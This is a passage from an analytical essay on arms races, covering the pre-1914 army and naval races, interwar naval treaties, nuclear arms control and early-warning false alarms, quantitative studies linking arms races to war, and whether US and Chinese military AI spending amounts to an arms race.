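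The plan also meant that Germany could not wait to find out why Russia was mobilising. Even if Russia mobilised only against Austria-Hungary, each day of waiting used up time Germany needed to beat France. On 1 August 1914 a mistaken report from London suggested that France might stay out of the war, and Kaiser Wilhelm II asked for the whole army to go east instead. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, told him that nobody could improvise the movement of a million men. By then the timetable left the Kaiser almost no choice, but the General Staff had written it, and had stopped preparing an alternative plan for the east only the year before.

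### Why war came in 1914

Germany's leaders thought they could win a war in 1914 but doubted they could win one a few years later. The French army was full of new recruits and short of heavy artillery, while the German law of 1913 enlarging the army was already largely in effect. By 1917 the French and Russian reforms would be complete. Germany would find it hard to respond with another increase, because it had paid for the last one with a one-time tax on wealth that passed only with Socialist votes. In June 1914 Moltke wished that things would finally boil over, "the sooner, the better for us". Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the chancellor in 1914, conceded after the war that it had been, in a way, a preventive war.

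The race also made France and Russia less willing to give way to an alliance that was ready to fight because its lead was disappearing. Russia had backed down over Bosnia in 1909 because its army was in no state to fight. By 1914 the two allies had caught up and were ready to fight too. The French General Staff thought they could win, and the Russian war minister supported a firm line.

An earlier race shows that this situation need not end in war. Between 1887 and 1893 the German army budget roughly doubled and the European powers passed one army law after another. Russia increased its garrison in Poland from 227,000 men in 1883 to 610,000 in 1893. In 1887 Moltke's uncle, also named Helmuth von Moltke and then chief of the General Staff, advocated a preventive war against Russia, but Chancellor Otto von Bismarck overruled him. Stevenson gives several reasons why peace held. French fortresses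 seemed to rule out a quick victory, so Germany had no promising plan of attack. France and Russia were fairly easy to deter, and the great powers' most serious quarrels soon moved to Africa and Asia. In the terms of Jervis's table, Germany's leaders in 1887 believed that defence had the advantage, unlike their successors in 1914.

Historians disagree about whether the naval race or the land race did more to bring about the First World War. Stevenson thinks the land race bore more directly on the war's outbreak and timing, but he calls it a necessary condition that is far from a full explanation. He points out that as late as the spring of 1914, Germany was considering new railways and fortresses as other ways to keep its advantage. Bönker agrees that the naval race did not cause the decision for war, but holds that it poisoned relations and fed German fears of losing their place as a world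 power.

Brose gives the naval race a larger role. He argues that it helped turn a European war into a world war, because British leaders feared what Germany could do at sea after defeating France. Days before entering the war, Britain also seized two battleships that its yards had built for Turkey, and the resulting anger helped bring Turkey in on the German side. The three accounts mostly explain different things. The land race better explains why Germany chose 1914, and the naval race helps explain why Britain joined.

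### The Washington treaty and its gaps

After the war the winners began to race one another. The United States had set out in 1916 to build a navy second to none, Japan planned a fleet of eight new battleships and eight battlecruisers, and Britain ordered four huge battlecruisers in 1921 to keep up. None of them was eager to pay for these ships, and when their delegates met in Washington that November, Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, surprised them by proposing to scrap more than 60 American, British and Japanese capital ships, some of them half built.

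The treaty they signed in February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3 for the three largest navies. It also barred them from starting new capital ships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and set a limit of 35,000 tons per ship.

Japan had wanted 70 percent of American strength but settled for 60. American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams and learned that it would accept the lower figure if pressed. In return for Japan's concession, Britain and the United States agreed not to fortify most of their bases in the western Pacific, which made it harder for either to attack Japan. All three countries could therefore feel reasonably safe near home, despite the unequal numbers.

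The treaty ended the race in battleships for more than a decade, but put no limit on the number of smaller warships. It defined these as ships of up to 10,000 tons with guns of up to 8 inches, and every navy promptly began building cruisers to those limits. A conference in Geneva in 1927 broke up because Britain wanted many small cruisers to guard its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer and larger ones. A treaty signed in London in 1930 set totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy did not accept them.

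The Washington treaty set generous limits on aircraft carriers, as few admirals yet thought them decisive. It let the United States and Japan turn unfinished capital ships into carriers instead of scrapping them. Two of the Japanese carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, were converted in this way.

Many Japanese naval officers had resented the ratio from the start, and in December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the treaty. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The next year Japan began building the battleship *Yamato*, nearly twice the size the treaty had allowed. Japan's war in China and the American oil embargo did more than the end of the treaty to bring on war in the Pacific. But Japan, too, had reason to fight sooner rather than later, because the United States had approved an enormous naval expansion in 1940 and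 Japanese planners expected their relative strength to peak around the end of 1941.

### Nuclear weapons: numbers and the missile gap

The United States built the atomic bomb during the Second World War because it feared that Germany would get one first. The Soviet Union sped up its own project after the bombing of Hiroshima and tested a bomb in August 1949, several years before the date American intelligence had thought most likely. The United States responded by developing the hydrogen bomb, which both countries had by the mid-1950s.

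The American figures in this table are mostly declassified totals, while the Soviet and Russian ones are outside estimates.

| | United States | Soviet Union or Russia |
|---|---|---|
| **1950** | 299 | About 5 |
| **1960** | 18,638 | About 1,600 |
| **1967** (American peak) | 31,255 | About 8,400 |
| **1986** (Soviet peak) | About 23,300 | About 40,000 |
| **2025** (estimates, without retired warheads) | About 3,700 | About 4,300 |

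The American and Soviet warhead totals peaked almost twenty years apart. The American total fell while the Soviet one was growing fastest, contrary to what Richardson's reaction terms would suggest. This was partly because the United States was retiring thousands of small battlefield and air-defence weapons and improving the rest. A count of warheads does not show those improvements.

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that they were behind the Soviet Union in missiles. The Soviet Union had put the first satellite into orbit in 1957, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. American analysts estimated in 1958 that it could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on this "missile gap". Then satellite photographs began to arrive, and by September 1961 the estimate had dropped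 to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the actual number was probably about four.

As in 1909, the mistake was to count what the rival could build and fear that it would build it all. But Tirpitz had tried to persuade the British to lower their estimate, while Khrushchev encouraged the Americans to overestimate his strength. His bluff backfired. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for his weakness, which brought the two countries closer to nuclear war than at any other time.

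After overestimating Soviet missile numbers, the United States began to underestimate them. The Soviet Union built missiles steadily after the Cuban crisis and passed the American number around 1970. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter pointed out in 1974 that official American forecasts during the 1960s had repeatedly been too low.

### Warheads and missile defence

By then the race was turning to quality. In the 1960s the Soviet Union began building interceptors around Moscow to shoot down incoming missiles. The United States responded in part by putting several warheads on each missile, aimed at different targets, so that there would be too many to intercept. The first of these missiles, with three warheads each, entered service in 1970. The Soviet Union mastered the same technique a few years later. Its missiles were larger, and the biggest could carry ten warheads.

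Putting several warheads on each missile can make a stable balance unstable. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires everything destroys 500 silos and has no missiles left, while its victim still has 500. With ten warheads per missile, it can destroy all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800. Attacking first goes from pointless to very attractive, although neither side has added a missile. In reality, both countries also had missiles on submarines, which an attacker could not find, so the advantage of attacking first was much smaller than in this example.

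Missile defence can also make a first strike more tempting. A system that can stop 200 warheads is of little use against an attack by thousands, but it might stop most of what a badly damaged enemy fires back. Each side could therefore see the other's shield as part of a plan to attack, and this led them to the first treaties.

| Treaty | What it limited | What it left open | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
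| **ABM** (1972) | Missile defences, to two sites each and later one | Offensive missiles | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| **SALT I** interim agreement (1972) | Numbers of missile launchers | Warheads per missile; bombers | Expired in 1977 |
| **SALT II** (1979) | Missile launchers and bombers, to 2,400 each | Total warheads | Never ratified; both sides largely kept to it until 1986 |
| **INF** (1987) | Banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Similar missiles on ships and aircraft | The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
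| **START I** (1991) | Warheads, to 6,000 each by its counting rules | Stored and short-range warheads | Expired in 2009 |
| **New START** (2010) | Deployed long-range warheads, to 1,550 each | Stored and short-range warheads | Expired in February 2026 |

SALT I limited missile launchers but not warheads, so the United States and the Soviet Union put more warheads on each missile, and their long-range arsenals grew by thousands of warheads in the 1970s. The Washington treaty had similarly shifted naval competition from battleships to cruisers.

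The later treaties made real cuts possible. The INF treaty led to the destruction of almost 2,700 missiles, and its inspectors could visit bases and watch factory gates, much as Grey had proposed for shipyards in 1909. By then the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted to reduce military spending, which took perhaps 15 percent of the country's output, more than twice the American share. But the Soviet Union had spent heavily on its military for decades without giving up, so money does not fully explain the change. Gorbachev also came to believe that the West would not attack, and a leader who still feared an attack might have kept building.

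The United States and the Soviet Union fought or armed others in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan but avoided a major war with each other. Their nuclear arsenals probably made both more careful. It is hard to say how much the avoidance of a major war was due to deterrence and how much to luck.

### Machines in the decision to fight

Long-range missiles take about half an hour to fly between the two countries, and those launched from submarines can take much less. Leaders who feared losing their weapons in a first strike had only minutes to decide whether to fire them, and relied on automatic sensors to detect an attack. Those sensors and their computers raised false alarms several times.

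On 9 November 1979, software for a training exercise sent a simulated Soviet attack to the live displays at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not on board. Officers checked the satellite and radar data directly, found no missiles, and cancelled the alert within minutes.

On 3 June 1980, a computer chip costing less than a dollar failed in an American warning system. The system regularly sent test messages that listed zero incoming missiles, and the chip began to replace zeros with twos. Displays showed 2 missiles, then 220. Bomber crews started their engines before duty officers concluded that the numbers made no sense and that the sensors were detecting no missiles.

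In the best-known case, on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would not begin with five missiles. He also distrusted the system, which had gone into service before it was fully reliable, so he reported a false alarm without waiting for radar to confirm it. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

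People often credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. He had no power to launch missiles himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning or waited for radar to confirm it. But Soviet-American relations were very bad that autumn, and a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier. If Petrov had simply passed on what the screen showed, the country's leaders would have had a few minutes to decide how to respond.

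In all three incidents, someone noticed that the warning did not fit what they knew about real attacks. Deliberation took time, but it allowed people to catch the mistake. The record is skewed, since we would not have three reassuring stories if one of the alarms had led to war.

In January 1985 the Soviet Union went beyond warning systems and put into service Perimeter, a system designed to ensure retaliation even if an American strike killed the leadership. According to former Soviet officers, the leaders could switch it on in a crisis, and it would then use seismic, light and radiation sensors to look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and check whether it could still reach the General Staff. If it detected explosions and could not reach the General Staff, authority to launch passed to a small crew in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets that would fly across the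 country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

By these accounts, Soviet designers also considered a fully automatic version with no crew, known as the Dead Hand, but the leadership turned it down. Some writers still describe Perimeter as automatic, and Russia has published too little to settle the question. Russian commanders have said Perimeter still exists.

Perimeter was partly stabilising, because a leader who knows that retaliation is certain has less need to fire on an uncertain warning and can wait to see whether missiles land. But the Soviet Union kept it secret, so it could not deter an American leader who did not know about it. Perimeter also created a new way for a war to start by mistake, if someone switched it on in a crisis and its sensors were then wrong.

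In all of these cases the machines were weapons. Computers supplied the evidence or relayed the authority to fire, and people still decided whether to fire, though they had less and less time to do so. Moltke's railway timetable, drawn up on paper, had narrowed the choice in a similar way.

### The arsenals now

New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, which ended inspections and data exchanges, but said it would keep to the limits. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe those limits for a year after the treaty ran out. It expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. For the first time since 1972, no treaty limited the two countries' strategic weapons or their defences against such weapons.

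The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that at the start of 2025 the two countries held almost 90 percent of the world's roughly 12,200 warheads, including retired ones awaiting dismantlement. Each had about 1,700 deployed on long-range missiles or at bomber bases. Both could deploy more fairly quickly, because many of their missiles have room for more warheads and both countries have others in storage.

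China had about 600 warheads and was adding around 100 a year, which turns a two-country race into something closer to a three-country race. If the United States builds enough to match Russia and China combined, each of them will face an American force larger than its own.

Missile defence is again part of the competition. In 2018 Putin presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone as answers to the American withdrawal from the ABM treaty. New START, which counted ballistic missiles and bombers, did not cover these two weapons. In 2025 the United States announced Golden Dome, a missile shield meant to protect the whole country.

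### What the races share and where they differ

The scares of 1909 and the late 1950s were exaggerated. Better information could have calmed both, and in 1961 satellites did calm the second. In the army race, however, Moltke's forecast of the Russian army's strength in 1917 was roughly right, so more accurate intelligence would only have confirmed that Germany was about to lose its advantage. Knowing a rival's strength can correct a mistaken belief, but it doesn't help when one side has good reason to expect to be weaker later.

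In the naval and nuclear races, the leading country introduced a new technology that made earlier weapons counts obsolete. Britain introduced a ship that made old battleships worthless, although it had the most to lose. The United States was the first to put several warheads on one missile, and within a decade Americans were worrying about what larger Soviet missiles could do with the same technology. The governments accepted these risks because they expected a rival to go ahead if they did not. The army race relied on conscription and railways, which were not new, and it ended in the worst war of the four cases.

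Running out of money made Germany give up the naval race, brought the naval powers to negotiate in Washington, and helped persuade Gorbachev to disarm. But in 1914 it made war more attractive, because Germany could not afford the next round of the race on land and its enemies could. This resembles the case in Fearon's model where states would rather fight than pay for a stable balance. Germany could lose the naval race and still be safe behind its army, but its leaders believed nothing would protect it if it lost the race on land.

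The Washington treaty and SALT I both pushed competition into weapons whose numbers they did not limit. After the Washington treaty, the race in cruisers was milder than the battleship race it replaced, because a 10,000-ton cruiser cost far less than a battleship and threatened less. The race to add warheads after SALT I was more dangerous than the one it replaced, since warheads were cheap to add and made a first strike more tempting.

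## Whether arms races lead to war

Of these four races, only the one between Europe's armies led more or less directly to war. Four famous cases are a poor guide to how often arms races lead to war, because people remember the races that ended badly. Since the 1970s, political scientists have studied lists of disputes in which states threatened or used force against each other. They check whether both sides had been building up arms beforehand, then compare how many disputes became wars with and without such a buildup.

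### Counting disputes

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. He multiplied the growth rates of the two sides' military spending and counted an arms race where the product was high. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with only 3 of the other 71. Wallace concluded that arms races were at the very least an early warning of war and might well help cause it, and he drew lessons for SALT II, which Americans were then debating.

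Few things in politics predict anything that well, and other researchers soon looked for problems with the result. One was that Wallace split the world wars into pairs of countries and counted each pair separately. In August 1914, Germany and Austria-Hungary each went to war with Russia, France and Britain, which made six cases. These wars began within a fortnight for largely the same reasons, so they were not independent pieces of evidence. Wallace also included the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when the Second World War had been going on for years.

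Wallace's index was also a problem because it multiplied the two countries' rates of spending growth. If one country's spending grows by 30 percent a year and the other's by 4 percent, the product is 120, almost the same as when both grow by 11 percent. The index could therefore count a one-sided build-up as an arms race. Wallace never published his index values, and his critics could not reproduce them.

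Diehl (1983) replied to Wallace in a paper that borrowed his title, *Arms Races and Escalation*. Diehl stopped counting the pieces of the world wars separately and counted an arms race only when both sides built up. That left 86 disputes between 1816 and 1970. Of the 12 that followed a mutual build-up, 3 led to war, as did 10 of the other 74. (Some later accounts swap two cells of the table and give 3 of 13 and 9 of 73.) Diehl saw no real relationship between build-ups and war, even when he treated the two centuries separately or allowed for one-sided build-ups.

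Twelve disputes can't quite support that conclusion. If arms races made no difference, about 2 of the 12 should have become wars, and 3 did. Diehl's figures show that Wallace's gap was far too wide, but they don't rule out a smaller one.

Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the matter by applying the critics' own measures of arms races to several lists of disputes. The link with war was positive and significant in every test. In one, which applied Diehl's measure to all disputes between major powers, 14 of the 53 disputes that followed an arms race became wars, compared with 17 of the other 204. If arms races made no difference, about 6 of the 53 would have become wars, and a gap this large would arise by chance only about 3 times in 10,000.

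The odds are weaker evidence than they seem, because the calculation treats every dispute as independent even though the same countries have repeated disputes. Sample found that removing the controversial pairs from the world wars changed little, but that doesn't show what would happen if all the world war pairs were removed.

Newer data cover 2,324 confrontations between strategic rivals, meaning states whose leaders regard each other as enemies. A conflict counts as a war only if at least 1,000 people died, and the measure of build-ups is still provisional. The gap in war rates between confrontations with and without build-ups is similar to the one Sample found.

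| | Wars after a mutual build-up | Wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| **Wallace** | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| **Diehl** | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |
| **Sample** | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| **Newer data on rivals** | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

All the counts except Wallace's roughly agree that between a fifth and a quarter of the disputes that followed a build-up became wars, about two to three times the rate for other disputes. Sample adds that many of the races Wallace and Diehl recorded as peaceful were between countries that went to war within five years. This makes the races look more dangerous only if rivals who were not racing went to war less often over the same five years.

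Even if arms races caused the entire difference, they would account for only about 10 of the 31 wars in Sample's test and 12 of the 200 in the newer data, so most wars need some other explanation. Richardson had already noticed that historians mentioned an arms race for only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929, though he suspected they had missed some.

Richardson also thought the dangerous races were those that were speeding up, since a fast build-up that is slowing down may be approaching a balance. Later researchers mostly measured how fast spending grew and ignored whether the growth was accelerating. If Richardson was right, their averages mix dangerous races with fairly harmless ones.

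### The disputes that never happened

All of these counts start from disputes, so they leave out any case in which arming deterred a rival from starting one. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals arm and 100 do not. Among the pairs that do not arm, 40 have a dispute and 4 go to war. Among those that arm, only 10 have a dispute, because arming deters all but the most determined rivals, and 3 go to war. Someone who looked only at disputes would find that 30 percent became wars after an arms race and 10 percent otherwise. Arms races would seem to triple the risk of war, even though they had reduced the number of wars from 4 to 3.

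Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, avoided this selection problem by identifying arms races first, whether or not a dispute followed. Between 1816 and 1993, strategic rivals that were in an arms race had more disputes and more wars than rivals that were not. If arms races usually deterred conflict, the racing rivals should have had fewer disputes. The finding is an average, so some races may still have prevented wars.

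The game-theory article *Arms Races and the Opportunity for Peace* raises the opposite worry, that tests of deterrence are likely to be biased towards finding that it works. In its model, war and peace can each occur with or without an arms race, and the lack of a race can sometimes lead to violence.

### Arming because war is coming

Two governments that expect to fight each other will both buy weapons, so if they then fight, the weapons may have had little to do with it. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) answered Sample by asking whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious, and called for tests that consider several causes of war together.

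Hostility is the obvious candidate for a common cause of arms races and war. Gibler and colleagues used a statistical model that treats the start of a dispute and its escalation to war as separate steps, and arms races were still associated with both. Rider, Findley and Diehl (2011) found that the link between arms races and war depends on long-standing rivalry. This could mean that arms races are only a symptom of rivalry, or that rivals assume the worst when the other side arms, in which case the race itself may help cause war.

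*Anticipating War?* (Sample 2016) examined wars over territory and found that states do prepare for a war they see coming, but that they start their final preparations after relations have deteriorated over time. This fits the "steps to war" theory, which holds that a territorial dispute is fairly unlikely to end in war until policies such as arms build-ups escalate it. On this account, states expect war partly because of earlier arming, so it is a mistake to treat expectation and arming as rival explanations.

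Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou think the statistical debate has stalled because spending figures do not reveal motives. Two countries may raise their military budgets at the same time by coincidence, or because each fears a third. Classifying the two as rivals does not solve this problem. One classification counts Greece and the Ottoman Empire (later Turkey) as rivals continuously from 1827 to 1930, so the label cannot explain why they armed in one decade and not another.

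Greece and Turkey are another example of how much the figures can leave out. After losing to the Greek navy in the First Balkan War, the Ottoman Empire ordered two modern battleships. Greece ordered its own, but the Ottoman ships were due to arrive first, and the Greek prime minister, Eleftherios Venizelos, seriously considered a preventive war. Then the First World War began and Britain seized the Ottoman ships. Nioutsikos and colleagues point out that some researchers have found no mutual build-up anywhere in the history of the two countries, which fought each other four times. Yet this arms race very nearly caused a war. A study of budgets and outcomes might have included the Greek orders, but it would not have shown that Venizelos considered attacking first.

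### The case for larger arsenals

Among major powers, the link Sample found holds only before 1945. Nuclear weapons may have made racing rivals more careful. Major powers have also hardly fought each other since then, so there are almost no wars to link to arms races. Because nearly all earlier work had covered major powers, Sample (2002), in *The Outcomes of Military Buildups*, asked whether minor powers behaved the same way. According to Nioutsikos and colleagues, adding minor powers largely confirmed the difference between the two periods. Both explanations fit this result somewhat poorly, since minor powers have fought many wars since 1945 and few of them have nuclear weapons.

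Intriligator and Brito (1984), in *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?*, used a model of a missile war between two countries to argue that a nuclear build-up might make war less likely. They found that an arms race could lead to peace, and disarmament to war, depending on how large the two arsenals were at the start and end.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that two countries have the same number of missiles, each missile fired at the enemy's arsenal destroys half a missile on average, and neither leader will attack if at least 100 enemy missiles would survive to fire back. An attacker that fires everything leaves 500 enemy missiles if each side started with 1,000, which is enough to deter the attack, but only 50 if each started with 100. Deterrence requires at least 200 missiles on each side, so two countries that disarm from 1,000 each to 150 make themselves less safe.

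If better guidance let each missile destroy 0.95 missiles on average, only 50 of 1,000 would survive, and the threshold would rise to 2,000. Two countries with 3,000 missiles each would still be safe, because 150 would survive. Intriligator and Brito concluded that the American and Soviet build-up of the 1960s and 1970s had reduced the chance of war and provided insurance against improvements in the weapons. They also found that a race in quality could make a crisis less stable.

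Mayer (1986), in *Arms Races and War Initiation*, objected that these results depend on questionable assumptions about when leaders would attack and what a nuclear war would be like. The example's result depends on the figure of 100. A leader who would not risk losing even one city is deterred by far fewer missiles, so most of the build-up is unnecessary. The example also leaves out wars that begin with a false alarm, which a bigger arsenal does nothing to prevent.

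In *Military Spending and War*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) used 75 years of data on 161 countries to look for evidence that military spending deters conflict. They counted a country as in conflict if it was fighting another state or a rebel group and at least 25 people died in battle that year. They compared each country's high-spending years with its low-spending ones, allowing for worldwide trends and for whether it had recently been in conflict.

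Higher spending did not raise the risk of conflict over the next two or three years, and about ten years later the risk was slightly lower. A 12 percent increase, the typical year-to-year change, was associated with a fall of about 0.6 percentage points from an average of 26 percent. A country that raised its spending by 12 percent every year for ten years would roughly triple its budget and lower the risk to about 24 percent.

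Nearly all of that came from fewer conflicts with rebels and other non-state groups. Benmelech and Monteiro found no discernible effect on conflict between states. For pairs of countries, they found no significant effect on direct fighting, and found one only when they also counted indirect conflict, such as backing the other country's enemies. By that broader measure, an 11 percent rise in the pair's combined spending was associated with a fall of about 5 percent in the risk of conflict ten years later, from an average of only 2 percent. These results rest on at most 61 conflicts. Combined spending can also rise when only one side arms, so the results test whether arms in general, rather than arms races, prevent conflict.

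Benmelech and Monteiro argue that the true deterrent effect is probably larger than their estimate, since governments that expect trouble spend more, which makes spending look more dangerous than it is. Over ten years, the estimate could also overstate the effect. If governments arm during a dangerous period that then passes, conflict will fall whether or not the weapons helped. The same 12 percent increase was associated with a 3.6 percent fall in the risk for democracies but a rise of just under 1 percent for autocracies, perhaps because autocracies more often arm to attack.

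Higher military spending made wars deadlier. When the countries in a conflict spent 12 percent more between them, annual battle deaths rose by 1.8 percent. The frequency of war barely changed, although deterrence theory predicts that wars should become rarer as they become more destructive.

### What carries over to machines

The evidence supports a modest association between arms races and war. Disputes between states that have both been arming become wars more often than other disputes, although most still end without war. Some of this association probably exists because hostility causes both arming and war. The evidence also comes from few wars, and the sample includes only human governments.

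Much of this should still apply when the weapons are autonomous, because the same governments would have the same enemies. A build-up of autonomous weapons between India and Pakistan would be more worrying than one between Norway and Sweden. But researchers detect build-ups from budgets, which change slowly over several years. A software update could make a fleet of drones much more dangerous in a day without costing anything, and neither researchers nor neighbouring governments would see the change in the budget.

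The sample also includes no governments that could fight without losing soldiers. Every leader in it knew that war would kill some of their own people, which presumably kept some disputes from getting worse. If machines replace soldiers, a larger share of disputes might become wars even if arms races have the same effect as before. Researchers would also need a new definition of war, because a battle that destroyed thousands of machines but killed nobody would not count as a war in data that define war by deaths.

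The studies compare pairs of states, which keep their identities for decades and have long histories with each other. It is unclear how to count AI systems as parties, because one system could run as thousands of copies that might act as a single party or as many. Two new systems would also have no past disputes to mark them as rivals. Since the danger of arms races seems to depend on long-standing rivalry, the figures for states give little idea of how often a race between such systems would end in war.

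## Whether military AI is an arms race today

In 2015 a group of AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable". Many officials and journalists now write as if that race has begun. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military AI does not meet the definition of an arms race that Wallace used in his study of disputes and war.

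Wallace defines an arms race as "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays of two or more nations". The growth must come from the rivalry, not from unrelated causes at home. The nations' foreign and defence policies must depend heavily on each other, and their capabilities must be roughly comparable. Wallace took growth of 4 to 5 percent a year, after inflation, as the historical norm. In an arms race, spending grows by more than 10 percent a year and sometimes by 20 to 25 percent.

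Scharre accepted that the United States and China are arguably rivals of the right kind. But AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, rather than a weapon like a missile or a tank, and most of the money invested in it is private and has nothing to do with weapons. Military spending on it was also small. Bloomberg Government had found about $5 billion of AI research in the US defence budget for fiscal 2020, roughly 0.7 percent of the total. Doubling that in one year would have raised the defence budget by only 0.7 percent, so AI could not have been causing growth of the size Wallace had in mind.

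### The American budgets

The figures are now much larger, but many of the most quoted ones are requests that Congress has not approved. In April 2026 the US Defense Department (also called the Department of War) asked for $1.45 trillion for fiscal 2027. $350 billion of that depended on a separate reconciliation bill, which needs only a simple majority in each house.

| | Approved for 2026 | Requested for 2027 | Backed by committees for 2027 |
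|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole department** | $1,009 billion | $1,450 billion | About $1,100 billion |
| **Defense Autonomous Warfare Group** | $0.2 billion | $54.6 billion | $1 billion, to which Senate appropriators would add $3 billion |
| **AI Arsenal** (government-owned data centres) | New in 2027 | $29.5 billion or $46.0 billion, depending on the document | Nothing |

By late November 2026, none of the committees' figures had become law.

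The approved total for 2026 was 17 percent above the $862 billion of 2025, according to the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026). After inflation of about 3 percent, the increase is still well over Wallace's 10 percent. But the regular budget grew by only 1 percent, and the rest of the increase came from a one-off law passed in July 2025. Wallace also counted outlays, meaning money actually spent, and the Pentagon has been slow to spend what the law provided. The Senate Appropriations Committee complained that almost a year after the law passed, the department had committed only half of the money.

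Whether 2026 was a spurt or the start of a trend depends on what Congress does next. The committees backed $1.1 trillion, which is $91 billion more than the 2026 total, according to Forecast International's *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 Spending Plans* (2026). Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, expected the final figure to be closer to $1 trillion, Beinart reported in *Coons* (2026). At $1.1 trillion, growth since 2025 would average 13 percent a year, or about 10 percent after inflation, which is on the edge of Wallace's range for an arms race. At $1 trillion, it would average just under 8 percent, or about 5 percent after inflation, which Wallace would have considered normal.

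The most striking request in the budget was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that develops and tests drones and that took over Replicator, the Biden administration's programme to buy thousands of cheap drones. The request was about 240 times what the office had received for 2026. All but $1 billion of it depended on reconciliation, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026).

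Some of that jump came from regrouping spending. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request combined all of the department's spending on uncrewed systems, including training and maintenance. The request also included $14.4 billion for defences against other countries' drones. The reconciliation bill now looks unlikely to pass. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said in November that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

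AI's share of the budget is harder to track because the categories keep changing. For 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, mostly for drones, which was 1.3 percent of its total request (CDO Magazine, *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request*, 2025). For 2027 it requested $58.5 billion for AI and command networks and $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, together nearly 8 percent of the total request. Excluding the funds that depended on reconciliation leaves $27.3 billion, or about 2.5 percent of a $1.1 trillion budget.

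That is more than five times Bloomberg Government's figure for 2020. The real growth is smaller, because the 2020 estimate covered only AI research, while the new budget lines include remotely piloted aircraft and communications. Still, the department asked for $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, three-quarters of what it asked for to maintain and replace the country's nuclear forces.

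### China's half of the test

China's official defence budget has grown by about 7 percent a year since 2020. Most outside analysts think the true total is higher but growing at a similar rate. China does not publish what its armed forces spend on AI. In 2021, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used Chinese military purchasing records from 2020 to estimate that the country was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI systems. That was a little under 1 percent of its official budget, close to the American share at the time. The estimate is old and excludes secret purchases.

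Growth of 7 percent is above Wallace's norm but below his threshold. It is also below Diehl's threshold, which required both sides to average at least 8 percent a year for three years. The result is less clear on Wallace's index, which multiplies the two countries' growth rates. For 2026 alone the index is about 98, almost the same as for two countries each growing at 10 percent, but only because of the sharp rise in American spending.

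Not all of the growth in American spending is due to China, either. Rogers thought any reconciliation bill would have to be smaller and deal with "the hole in the defense budget that Venezuela and Iran have created". Replacing missiles fired at Iran is not part of a race with Beijing, although some of the same types of missile would matter in a war over Taiwan.

Judging by approved funding, Scharre's conclusion therefore still holds for the United States and China, but it is less secure than it was in 2021. If Congress had approved the whole drone request and China had matched it, it would be hard to call the result anything but an arms race, because a drone that carries explosives is a weapon even if the technology in it also has civilian uses.

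### Others who reject the label

Scharre still held his view in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025. He estimated that AI made up roughly 1 percent of the US defence budget and called the rivalry with China an "adoption competition". He said that getting a technology first mattered less in past military revolutions than working out how to use it, since both sides had tanks, for example, before either knew what to do with them.

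James Lewis, in an essay for the Washington research organisation CEPA, argues that AI is a commercial competition rather than an arms race. Dozens of private companies build AI for profit, he writes, and the best measures of who is ahead are revenue and market share. He adds that nobody talked about an "internet arms race" 25 years ago, although the internet changed a great deal. This is a good argument about chatbots, but it doesn't help much in assessing military spending, such as the $54 billion that one government office wants for drones.

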